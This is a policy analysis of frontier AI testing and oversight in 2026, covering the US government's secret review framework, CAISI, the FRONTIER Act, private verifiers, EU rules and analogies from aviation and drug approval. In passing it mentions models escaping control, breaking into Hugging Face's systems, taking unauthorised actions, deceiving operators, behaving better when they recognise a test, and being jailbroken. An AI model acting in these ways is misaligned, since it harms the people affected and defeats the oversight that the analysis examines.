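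Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The group soon sued, accusing the government of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models (quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Allen (2026) explained the suit on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request that covered the framework, the terms for companies that join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole scheme.

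On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the requested records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, the day before the deadline. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

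The government cited three exemptions to withhold the framework, covering classified information, information that another law makes secret, and internal or legally privileged discussions. The first could well apply to test questions or the threshold score. The third is harder to defend for a finished framework, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that it doesn't cover the final policies an agency applies. Officials maintained that they couldn't release even part of any record, although some of what the group wanted, such as the legal authority for the scheme, would be of little use to a hacker.

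*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress had also attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

In October the president added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its 15 October meeting. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build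 a system for developers to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents.

Such warnings would come after something had gone wrong, though sometimes before a release. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. CAISI and the NSA could use incident reports to decide what to test for next, but only if the officials who receive the reports pass them on.

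### Public money and secret results

If officials share a taxpayer-funded test result only among themselves, it is what economists call a club good rather than a public good, because a group can share it but keep it from outsiders. A developer's unpublished risk assessment isn't a public good either.

Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can break into a common type of pump controller. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. If officials confidentially brief only the operators of the 500 largest, the other 99% get no warning. If officials announce the finding publicly, every operator can disconnect its controllers from the internet, but criminals also learn where to try the model. The executive order's clearinghouse is meant to distribute fixes without a public announcement. That works for flaws that somebody can patch, but less well for a general warning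 that attacks are about to become easier.

There are other good reasons for secrecy. If the benchmark's questions were public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model's score would no longer measure how well it handles an unfamiliar target. Developers may also show more to a tester that keeps their trade secrets, and the order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property.

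None of these reasons covers everything the US government has withheld. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the rules and the pass mark. The government could likewise publish how the process works, which models it has tested, for how long, and whether each one crossed the threshold. Even the result alone might help an attacker choose a model, but developers already publish it, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

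CAISI has no customers to lose, so it doesn't face the pressure to publish that a company faces when customers treat silence as a bad sign. When CAISI publishes nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether it found no danger, found one and told only the developer, or never ran a test. A developer may benefit from this, because it can truthfully advertise that the government tested its model and leave out the result.

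Officials can still act on a secret finding by asking the developer for better safeguards, preparing the defences of federal systems or warning an ally. For some threats, these responses may be most of the benefit of testing, since few members of the public could do anything useful with details of a weapons test. But voters can't judge how well officials respond to a finding that is kept secret.

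### Political pressure

A government tester's superiors can replace its director, much as a private assessor's client can decline to renew a contract. In April 2026, CAISI got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since.

The White House has also become more involved in CAISI's work. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials in the spring to help manage CAISI, and that by October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI staff to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

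Critics worry that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, both of which it needs with a budget of $10m. Nobody has shown that political appointees changed a CAISI test result, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they had, now that the reports have stopped.

A government can also be too hard on a developer it dislikes. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully against Anthropic, and called its actions, including the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The dispute wasn't about a safety test, but it gives developers a reason to fear that a hostile government might use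 one against them.

The ruling also supports the opposite view, because the court did protect the company. Judges would find it harder to protect a developer when the benchmark is classified, because the developer may not see the questions or know how the NSA chose the threshold. The executive order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer would have to challenge a designation under some other law.

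### One agency with several jobs

Under the order, the NSA director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. No other body is responsible for checking whether the threshold is too high. The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because part of its work is breaking into foreign computers, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with that.

This conflict has caused harm before. For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and a tool for exploiting it. The tool leaked in April 2017, and a month later criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which spread to about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw shortly before the leak, but many organisations hadn't yet installed the fix. The Congressional Research Service raised a related concern about the new order,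 that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

An agency can set a standard and apply it without much trouble if it does both publicly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets American car safety standards, crash-tests cars and publishes the results. A carmaker or consumer group that thinks a test is badly designed can read the method and say so. Outside government, only developers or researchers whom officials choose to inform can do this for the classified benchmark. So the more secret a test has to be, the stronger the case for having a second body check it. Within government, that could be another agency with cleared staff or the congressional intelligence committees.

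### Delay and foreign models

Developers' main complaint about public testing is likely to be delay. In the earlier release example, a perfect test was worth $98m to society and cost $30m. If a government ran it and delayed the release by a month, the developer would lose nearly $17m in sales. Society would still be about $51m better off. But if the developer had already run an equally good test itself, the government's test would delay the release for no benefit.

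An agency can avoid most of the delay by testing while the developer is still running its own tests, which is roughly what the order proposes for models under development. But the model may change afterwards. A safeguard that works in early tests may fail in the version that goes on sale, so the agency would need to repeat at least some tests on that version.

The US government can't test a foreign developer's model before release unless the developer agrees, but it can test one afterwards if the developer lets people download it. CAISI did this in 2025 with several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Using a common jailbreak, it got the most secure of them to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The results were useful to companies choosing a model, but anyone who wanted to misuse DeepSeek's models could already download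 them.

Testing American models can give early warning of what foreign models may be able to do later, as well as inform decisions about release. If the most capable models are American, officials can learn from a test that one of them is able to attack hospitals, and the hospitals then have time to prepare before foreign models can do the same. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that testing American models only slows down the more careful side.

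### Senator Cantwell's plan

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a plan on 7 October 2026 that would divide the work among more bodies. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including ways to deal with loss of control. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Developers would have to report safety incidents and tell the public about risks and what they had done to reduce them.

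A committee aide said that national security experts would be well suited to testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, while an outside group might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This fits the record fairly well. The knowledge that only states have is about weapons and enemies, and private groups such as Apollo Research and METR have produced much of the published work on deceptive models.

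The plan best addresses the problem of one agency having several roles, because the body that writes the standard would no longer be the only one applying it. Continuous testing would also suit a product that changes after release, and might catch flaws like those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

It does less to reduce political pressure. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is part of the Commerce Department, so the people setting the standards would answer to the same officials as before. Cantwell had earlier co-sponsored a bill by the Republican senator Todd Young to write CAISI into law. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but by itself it wouldn't stop a president from replacing its director. A fixed term for the director and a requirement to publish results by a set date would help.

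The plan's disclosure rules apply to developers. A future administration could therefore run every test Cantwell wants and keep the results secret, unless a bill also required the government to release its findings.

Cantwell released principles rather than bill text, and did not specify whether violations would carry civil or criminal penalties. She was not involved in the AI bill that the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working on. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws. Cruz and Cantwell therefore both want someone other than the developer to judge a model, and the remaining question between them is how much of that work the government should do itself.

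## Private assessors licensed or assigned by government

A government can leave the testing of AI models to private organisations but decide which ones may do it, or which developer each one assesses. American lawmakers usually call such an assessor an independent verification organisation, or verifier. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list the American laws and bills on the subject in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn a state designation as verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result to support its case if it is sued.

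### From setting a goal to withdrawing a licence

A complete scheme has several steps, each of which solves a problem but can also fail in a new way. The government states the level of safety it wants and licenses assessors that seem able to deliver it. The assessors design and run tests, and certify developers that pass. The government then checks the assessors' work and withdraws the licences of those that do it badly.

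Setting a goal saves the government from writing detailed tests that might be out of date before they took effect. This works well when results are easy to measure. For example, a government could set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and see within months which private regulators were failing to meet it. Catastrophes are too rare to judge assessors this way. Suppose a careless assessor's clients together have a 2% chance each year of causing one. The assessor would still have a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of a clean record after five years. The government therefore has to judge the assessor's methods, so it still needs to know a good deal about testing.

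Licensing gives customers and officials some assurance that an assessor is competent, but it also gives assessors a reason to try to influence the licensing office. Many proposals for AI are modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. One of those firms, KPMG, hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50m fine in 2019.

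There may also be too few firms to license. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to the frontier developers. Strict licensing standards might therefore exclude almost everyone, and lax standards might just approve the people who already do the work.

Competition between licensed assessors should keep prices down and reward better methods, but developers may prefer whichever assessor asks the least of them. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to stop assessors from being lenient to win business, but it is less convincing when there are few firms, because the government can't easily do without any of them. In 2005, US prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters without putting the firm on trial, partly because they feared a conviction would leave only three large accounting firms.

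### Four designs

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator, but could choose and switch regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws on their idea to propose a voluntary version. Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay for assessment without letting them choose the assessor, and the Federation of American Scientists would use research centres that the government already funds.

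| Design | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | What a pass earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Developer | Developer, from licensed regulators | Compliance with the law |
| Voluntary certification (Ball) | Developer, by implication | Developer, from licensed certifiers | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by users |
| Pooled fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | Developers, through compulsory fees | Administrator of the fund | Evidence for regulators, courts and insurers, with no automatic benefit |
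| Research centres (Federation of American Scientists) | Taxpayers | The Pentagon | No reward; officials use the assessment to decide whether Executive Order 14409 covers the model |

#### Protection from lawsuits

In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which writes its own safety standards and audits its clients once a year. Nobody can sue a certified developer over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. People can still sue over what a developer does with its own models, for example if a model escapes during testing and defrauds strangers.

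Ball compares AI developers to phone companies, which don't have to compensate the victims of a fraudster who uses the phone. Ball argues that without some protection from liability, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first safety standards, and one bad ruling could delay the American industry for months. Ball also thinks competing certifiers would try methods a single regulator wouldn't, such as using AI agents to monitor developers.

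This reward is worth only as much as the legal risk it removes. In the earlier release example, the model had a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the developer expected a dangerous model to cost it $500m. If $400m of that would come from lawsuits over misuse, protection is worth 1% × $400m = $4m, which is too little to pay for a $30m test. If the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, protection would be worth $40m. So the offer appeals most to developers with the riskiest models, and certifiers would have to be good at spotting them. Ball also expects certification to bring in business, because large companies will want AI suppliers with a good reputation.

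Protection also reduces a developer's own reasons to be careful. In the example, a dangerous model earns the developer $200m and costs it $500m, so the developer would rather not release it. With protection, the cost falls to $100m and releasing the model becomes profitable. A court would probably call it reckless to release a model known to be dangerous, which would end the protection, but that gives developers a reason not to find out whether their models are dangerous. The scheme therefore depends on certifiers insisting on thorough tests. Ball offers a variant that would help by limiting full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500m of property damage, so developers could still face lawsuits over the largest disasters.

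Ball would have all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if the certifier lost its licence, to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient one. Suppose protection is worth $40m to a developer, and a lenient certifier would save it $10m in precautions. The developer would do better with the lenient certifier if the chance of losing protection was below 25%. It would be hard to make the risk that high, because Ball wants the commission to revoke licences only for serious misconduct. The commission might also hesitate to punish careful clients along with careless ones.

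#### A fund that developers pay into but don't control

Under the proposal from Kalkar and colleagues, developers would pay into a fund in advance, and its administrator would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would bid by submitting a plan that set out the question, the methods and the access they needed. A committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. The administrator would pay the winning firm for completing stages of the work, whatever it found, and the firm couldn't sell the developer advice on fixing any problems.

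If a developer refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would decide whether it had to. The assessor could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't earn a pass by withholding evidence. Part of the fund would pay for repeat assessments, which neither the developer nor the original assessor could block. The plan therefore combines assignment, central payment and back-checks, as did the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

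The plan's main drawback is that it requires many bodies that, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, don't exist yet. They also note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. A round of bids, a dispute over access and a retest could easily take longer than that, so the administrator would probably need assessors on standing contracts. Those assessors would have to please the administrator instead of developers, because officials who controlled the fund could stop giving work to a firm whose findings embarrassed them.

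Kalkar and colleagues also want verifiers to assess everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, in addition to catastrophic risks. That would create more work and attract more firms. But a firm that is good at checking hiring software may not be able to tell whether a model could help someone make a virus, so the shortage of assessors for catastrophic risks might remain.

#### Research centres

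The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would avoid much of this delay by using existing organisations. It names four possible assessors, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings, experience with AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the Pentagon. Those contracts restrict outside work, so the organisations don't rely on money from AI developers. They also don't have to follow civil-service pay scales, which makes it easier to hire specialists.

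The centres rely on government money. The federation treats their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and those relationships do save time. But the proposal is also meant to check the NSA's control of the classified threshold, and the NSA sponsors one of the four centres, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre could judge a developer independently, but it might be reluctant to tell its sponsor that the threshold was wrong. The Pentagon could largely avoid this conflict of interest by choosing a centre that the NSA doesn't sponsor.

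### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have written CAISI into law and overridden state AI rules for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It would also have had CAISI license verifiers to audit frontier models twice a year. The two representatives and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, which is narrower than the draft, on 23 July.

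Under the July bill, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license verifiers. Developers with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. Those with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn in AI spending would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Unlike the auditor, a verifier would also have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so a developer could not satisfy a verifier just by following a weak framework.

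The verifier reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with any permitted redactions. Officials can ask the under secretary to review those redactions. The under secretary can also order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary may issue an emergency order.

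These reports don't have to come before a release, so a company that released a model every two months could put out three between regular reports. A verifier must send an extra report if it decides that an earlier finding no longer holds, but the model may already be on sale by then.

Under the bill, the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard is weak. The model in the earlier example would bring in $200m and cause $100m of expected harm, so it would pass without the $30m test for danger. Yet running that test would leave society $68m better off. The under secretary could fix this when setting the minimum requirements for assessments, for instance by asking verifiers to judge whether a further precaution would be worth its cost.

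Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and where Ball was a fellow, welcomed the bill and praised the idea of competing verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill would limit that accountability by protecting verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. One argument for the protection is that a small nonprofit might otherwise refuse to assess a model that could cause $10bn of harm. The protection would be easier to accept if the under secretary regularly repeated some of the verifiers' tests.

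Another objection is that the bill would override state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the closely related frontier AI laws it would override. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called for changes to the bill and noted that it has no channel for whistleblowers to report violations. One national standard would save developers from following several sets of rules, but the states' duties are already law, and federally licensed verifiers would not be available right away. If the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed a verifier immediately afterwards, the largest developers would still have another year to hire one.

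In August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill, ahead of the full text (Targeted News Service). The revised bill would guarantee evaluators access and have the government assign evaluators to developers.

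The July bill already required developers to give verifiers the information they reasonably needed, with fines of up to $1m a day for refusing. Assignment is the bigger change, because a developer could no longer choose a lenient verifier or drop one that wrote a harsh report.

Assignment also removes some of the market competition that Fathom praised. If developers can't choose their verifier, they can't reward one for being quick or skilled, so the government has to do it. The government could misuse its power to assign verifiers by sending a friendly one to a company it likes and a hostile one to a company it doesn't. The administration's unlawful treatment of Anthropic gives developers reason to worry about this. Published criteria and a random draw among the qualified firms would make favouritism harder, if more than one firm qualified.

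### External evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable models, whether or not anyone outside the company takes part. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for an evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

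The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, because a shortage could otherwise block a safe model. But a developer might also fail to attract suitable evaluators because it offered poor access or too little time. The developer chooses and normally pays the evaluator, and the EU doesn't license evaluators for this work, so the arrangement is close to the developer-paid assessment described earlier, but backed by a public authority.

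That authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself if a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of outside experts can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert. In 2025 the office also invited bids for about €9m of technical help in assessing dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

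Developers that refuse access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with €20bn in sales, the maximum is €600m. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, penalties for refusing a verifier access would take well over a year to reach a similar total at $1m a day.

The AI Office's power lies mainly in the threat that it will check evaluators' work. If a developer hires a lenient evaluator, the office's own experts may find what the evaluator missed. The strength of this threat depends on the office's staff and its willingness to investigate, because the law doesn't require it to test every model. Developers can also release a model without waiting for the office's approval, so the office may well begin its evaluation when the model is already in use.

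### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation provides an example of a regulator relying on assessors that a company controls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let some manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf. Under a system that began at Boeing in 2009, the company selected these employees and its managers supervised them. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

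The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8bn to do all the work itself instead of delegating. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could, and American airlines had a very good safety record while delegation was in use.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this test, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns.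 In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5 degrees. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

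The inquiries disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. The House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Congress kept delegation, but a law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and forbids companies to interfere with their work.

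All the AI designs above use outside assessors, so none gives developers as much control as Boeing had. But regulatory markets, Ball's certification, the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the EU's Code of Practice have part of the same weakness, because the developer chooses its assessor and can switch to another. The pooled fund, the research centres and Trahan's revised bill remove that power.

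Even an assessor chosen by lottery could have missed the simulator test if Boeing had kept quiet about it. A right to see documents helps most when the assessor knows which ones to ask for, which is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers and for letting assessors work inside the company and talk to its engineers.

An office that licenses AI assessors could struggle to keep up with the industry, as the FAA did with Boeing. It would need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad test, and a budget as small as CAISI's would pay for few of them. It would also have to hear about late changes to a model. The FAA's certification engineers did not hear about those made to MCAS. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary define which modifications are substantial and order a new assessment after one, but the developer will usually know about a change first.

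## How the power to stop a release changes the assessment

In most of the arrangements described so far, the developer can release its model whatever the assessment finds, so the assessment may change little. But if a bad result lets someone else stop the release, the developer has a reason to keep the assessor from finding problems.

### When nothing follows from a bad result

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think that evaluations of frontier models do more harm than good. Evaluators assume that somebody will stop a model if it proves dangerous, but few laws provide for this, and the campaigners would rather see the effort go into passing such laws. They also object that evaluations let a developer carry on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, when they think the developer should have to show that its work is safe.

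Defenders of evaluations reply that legislators can't easily ban dangerous models until someone has worked out how to recognise them. If evaluators already exist, a new law only has to make developers use them. Defenders also credit evaluators with helping bring about the EU's AI Act and the American state laws.

Developers have sometimes acted on test results without being legally required to. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. But those problems would have affected OpenAI's own customers. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for compulsory independent evaluations and binding safety standards, because they thought transparency alone would fall short. Their case is stronger when the danger is to people other than the developer's customers.

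The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. In such cases, the developer can release the model if officials must show that it is dangerous before they can block it, but not if the developer needs approval first.

### The cost of stopping safe models

Tests make mistakes, so a power to stop dangerous models will also stop some safe ones. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test fails 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, 100 models produce these results:

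| | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Safe | 9.9 | 89.1 |

Only 0.9 of the 10.8 failed models, or about 8%, are dangerous, so if a government stops every failed model, eleven out of twelve stops will be mistakes.

It may still be right to stop every model that fails. Suppose, as in the earlier release example, that each model earns $200m and a dangerous one causes $10bn of harm. For every 100 models tested, stopping those that fail gives up 10.8 × $200m = $2.16bn of earnings and prevents 0.9 × $10bn = $9bn of harm, so society gains about $6.8bn before paying for the tests. At $30m each, the tests would cost $3bn. If a dangerous model caused only $2.4bn of harm, society would gain nothing even if the tests were free, because the harm prevented would equal the $2.16bn of lost earnings.

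As in the earlier example of false alarms, a developer that makes the decision alone would release every model that fails the test, because it expects to pay about $42m for the harm (8.3% × $500m), much less than the $200m it would earn. The test therefore protects the public only if someone else can stop the release.

Officials can make fewer mistakes by retesting a model that fails before they stop its release. If the second test is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, only 1.8 models in 100 fail both, and 45% of those are dangerous. Stopping only those models gains about $7.7bn, or $7.4bn after paying for the second tests. The second test must differ from the first, because a test that repeats the first one's mistakes adds no information.

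### How developers might respond

In the example, the power to stop failed models costs the developer an average of $17m per model, because the developer loses $21.6m in earnings and avoids $4.5m in expected damages. The developer would therefore be better off by that amount with a test that never failed a model.

A developer could make a dangerous model more likely to pass by proposing easy questions, giving assessors too little time, withholding the version without safeguards, or submitting a model with strict safeguards and loosening them later. If such tactics reduced the share of dangerous models that fail from 90% to 50%, society's gain from stopping failed models would drop from $6.8bn to $2.9bn per 100 models.

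Carmakers have faced a similar temptation, because they can't sell a car that fails its official emissions test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected the test and made the engine run more cleanly. Some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Outside researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Officials could likewise repeat some AI tests after release, on the version that customers use.

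The same power can also make developers improve their models. Suppose a model has failed its test, and safeguards costing $50m would remove the danger. A developer free to release the model anyway wouldn't add the safeguards, because they would save it only $42m in expected damages. If it couldn't sell the model without them, it would spend the $50m to earn $200m. But if it could get a weaker test for $10m, it would do that instead. The power to stop releases therefore works much better if the developer doesn't control the test.

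### Choosing when to stop testing

Even a developer that reports every result honestly can gain by choosing when to stop testing. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani modelled this problem in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). An applicant pays for research, and an official decides whether to approve the product. Both see the evidence as it comes in, and the applicant profits from approval whether or not the product is good.

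Suppose officials think that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If release earns the developer $200m and a dangerous model causes $10bn of harm, officials should approve the model once that chance falls to $200m/$10bn = 2%. The developer will therefore stop testing once the chance reaches 2%. If testing is free and the developer otherwise continues until it has proved the model dangerous, about 92% of such models will win approval. But 2% of the approved models will be dangerous, so an approved release causes 2% × $10bn = $200m of harm on average, which cancels out the developer's earnings and leaves society with no net benefit.

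Officials can do better by committing in advance to a stricter standard. If they insist that the chance fall to 0.5%, they will still approve about 90% of models, and each approved release will be worth an average of $150m to society. They have to stick to the standard, because once the chance falls to 2% they will be tempted to approve the model to save time.

A stricter standard also requires more research, and if that research costs enough, a developer will abandon some good models. Henry and Ottaviani found that when research is costly enough, society is better off letting the applicant decide when to stop it. Their finding is less likely to apply to a $30m test of a model that could cause $10bn of harm than to a study that costs nearly as much as the product is worth.

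### Approval of medicines

American drug regulation divides the work similarly. A company designs, runs and pays for the trials of its drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence and decides whether the drug can go on sale.

The FDA limits a drug company's control over the evidence. It can stop a trial from starting, and it often discusses the design of the main trials with the company beforehand. Later, its inspectors visit trial sites, and its statisticians reanalyse data on individual patients. The agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, but if the review is late, the drug stays off the market.

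Because the FDA can refuse approval, it also gets results that companies might not otherwise reveal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files with medical journals. The FDA had records of 74 trials and considered 38 of them positive, of which journals published 37. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 were presented as positive, and only three were presented as negative. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA considered 51% positive.

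Requiring approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics pointed out that the number had begun to fall before the law, and that some of the drugs that never reached the market might not have worked. Officials have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a harmful drug, its victims may blame them, but people who would have benefited from a rejected drug rarely find out.

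Such a system would be harder to run for AI. Researchers can count a drug's side effects in thousands of patients, but they can't ethically run a trial to see whether a model causes an epidemic. Drug trials often take years, while the leading AI developers release a new model about every two months. Unlike the organs monitored in a drug trial, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

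### Regulation or liability

The alternative to stopping a dangerous product is to hold its maker liable for the harm it causes. Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified four considerations for choosing between them.

Liability lets firms choose their own precautions, which is an advantage if they know more about the risk than officials do. AI developers usually know more about their models, but governments know more about some weapons and attackers.

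Shavell also asked whether firms could pay for all the harm they might cause, and whether they could escape being sued for it. Both favour regulation for catastrophic risk, because some harms would exceed a developer's assets and victims may be unable to show which model caused the harm.

The last consideration is administrative cost, which is usually lower for liability because courts act only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to check safe products as well as dangerous ones. This is a good argument for liability for most products, but a weaker one for frontier models, because there are few to check and the possible harm is very large. A regulator with ten times CAISI's budget would cost $100m a year. In the error example, stopping failed models is worth $68m per model tested, before subtracting the cost of testing, so testing two models a year would cover the regulator's budget.

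Shavell recommended using regulation and liability together for many risks. He also argued that complying with regulations shouldn't fully protect a firm from lawsuits, because some firms ought to do more than the rules require. An AI developer that discovers a new danger after passing an official test would be one such firm.

### The proposals of 2026

Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing under its testing scheme, so a general system of approval would need an act of Congress. Two developers proposed legislation in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends compulsory testing by CAISI without a power to block releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out several ways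 to do this.

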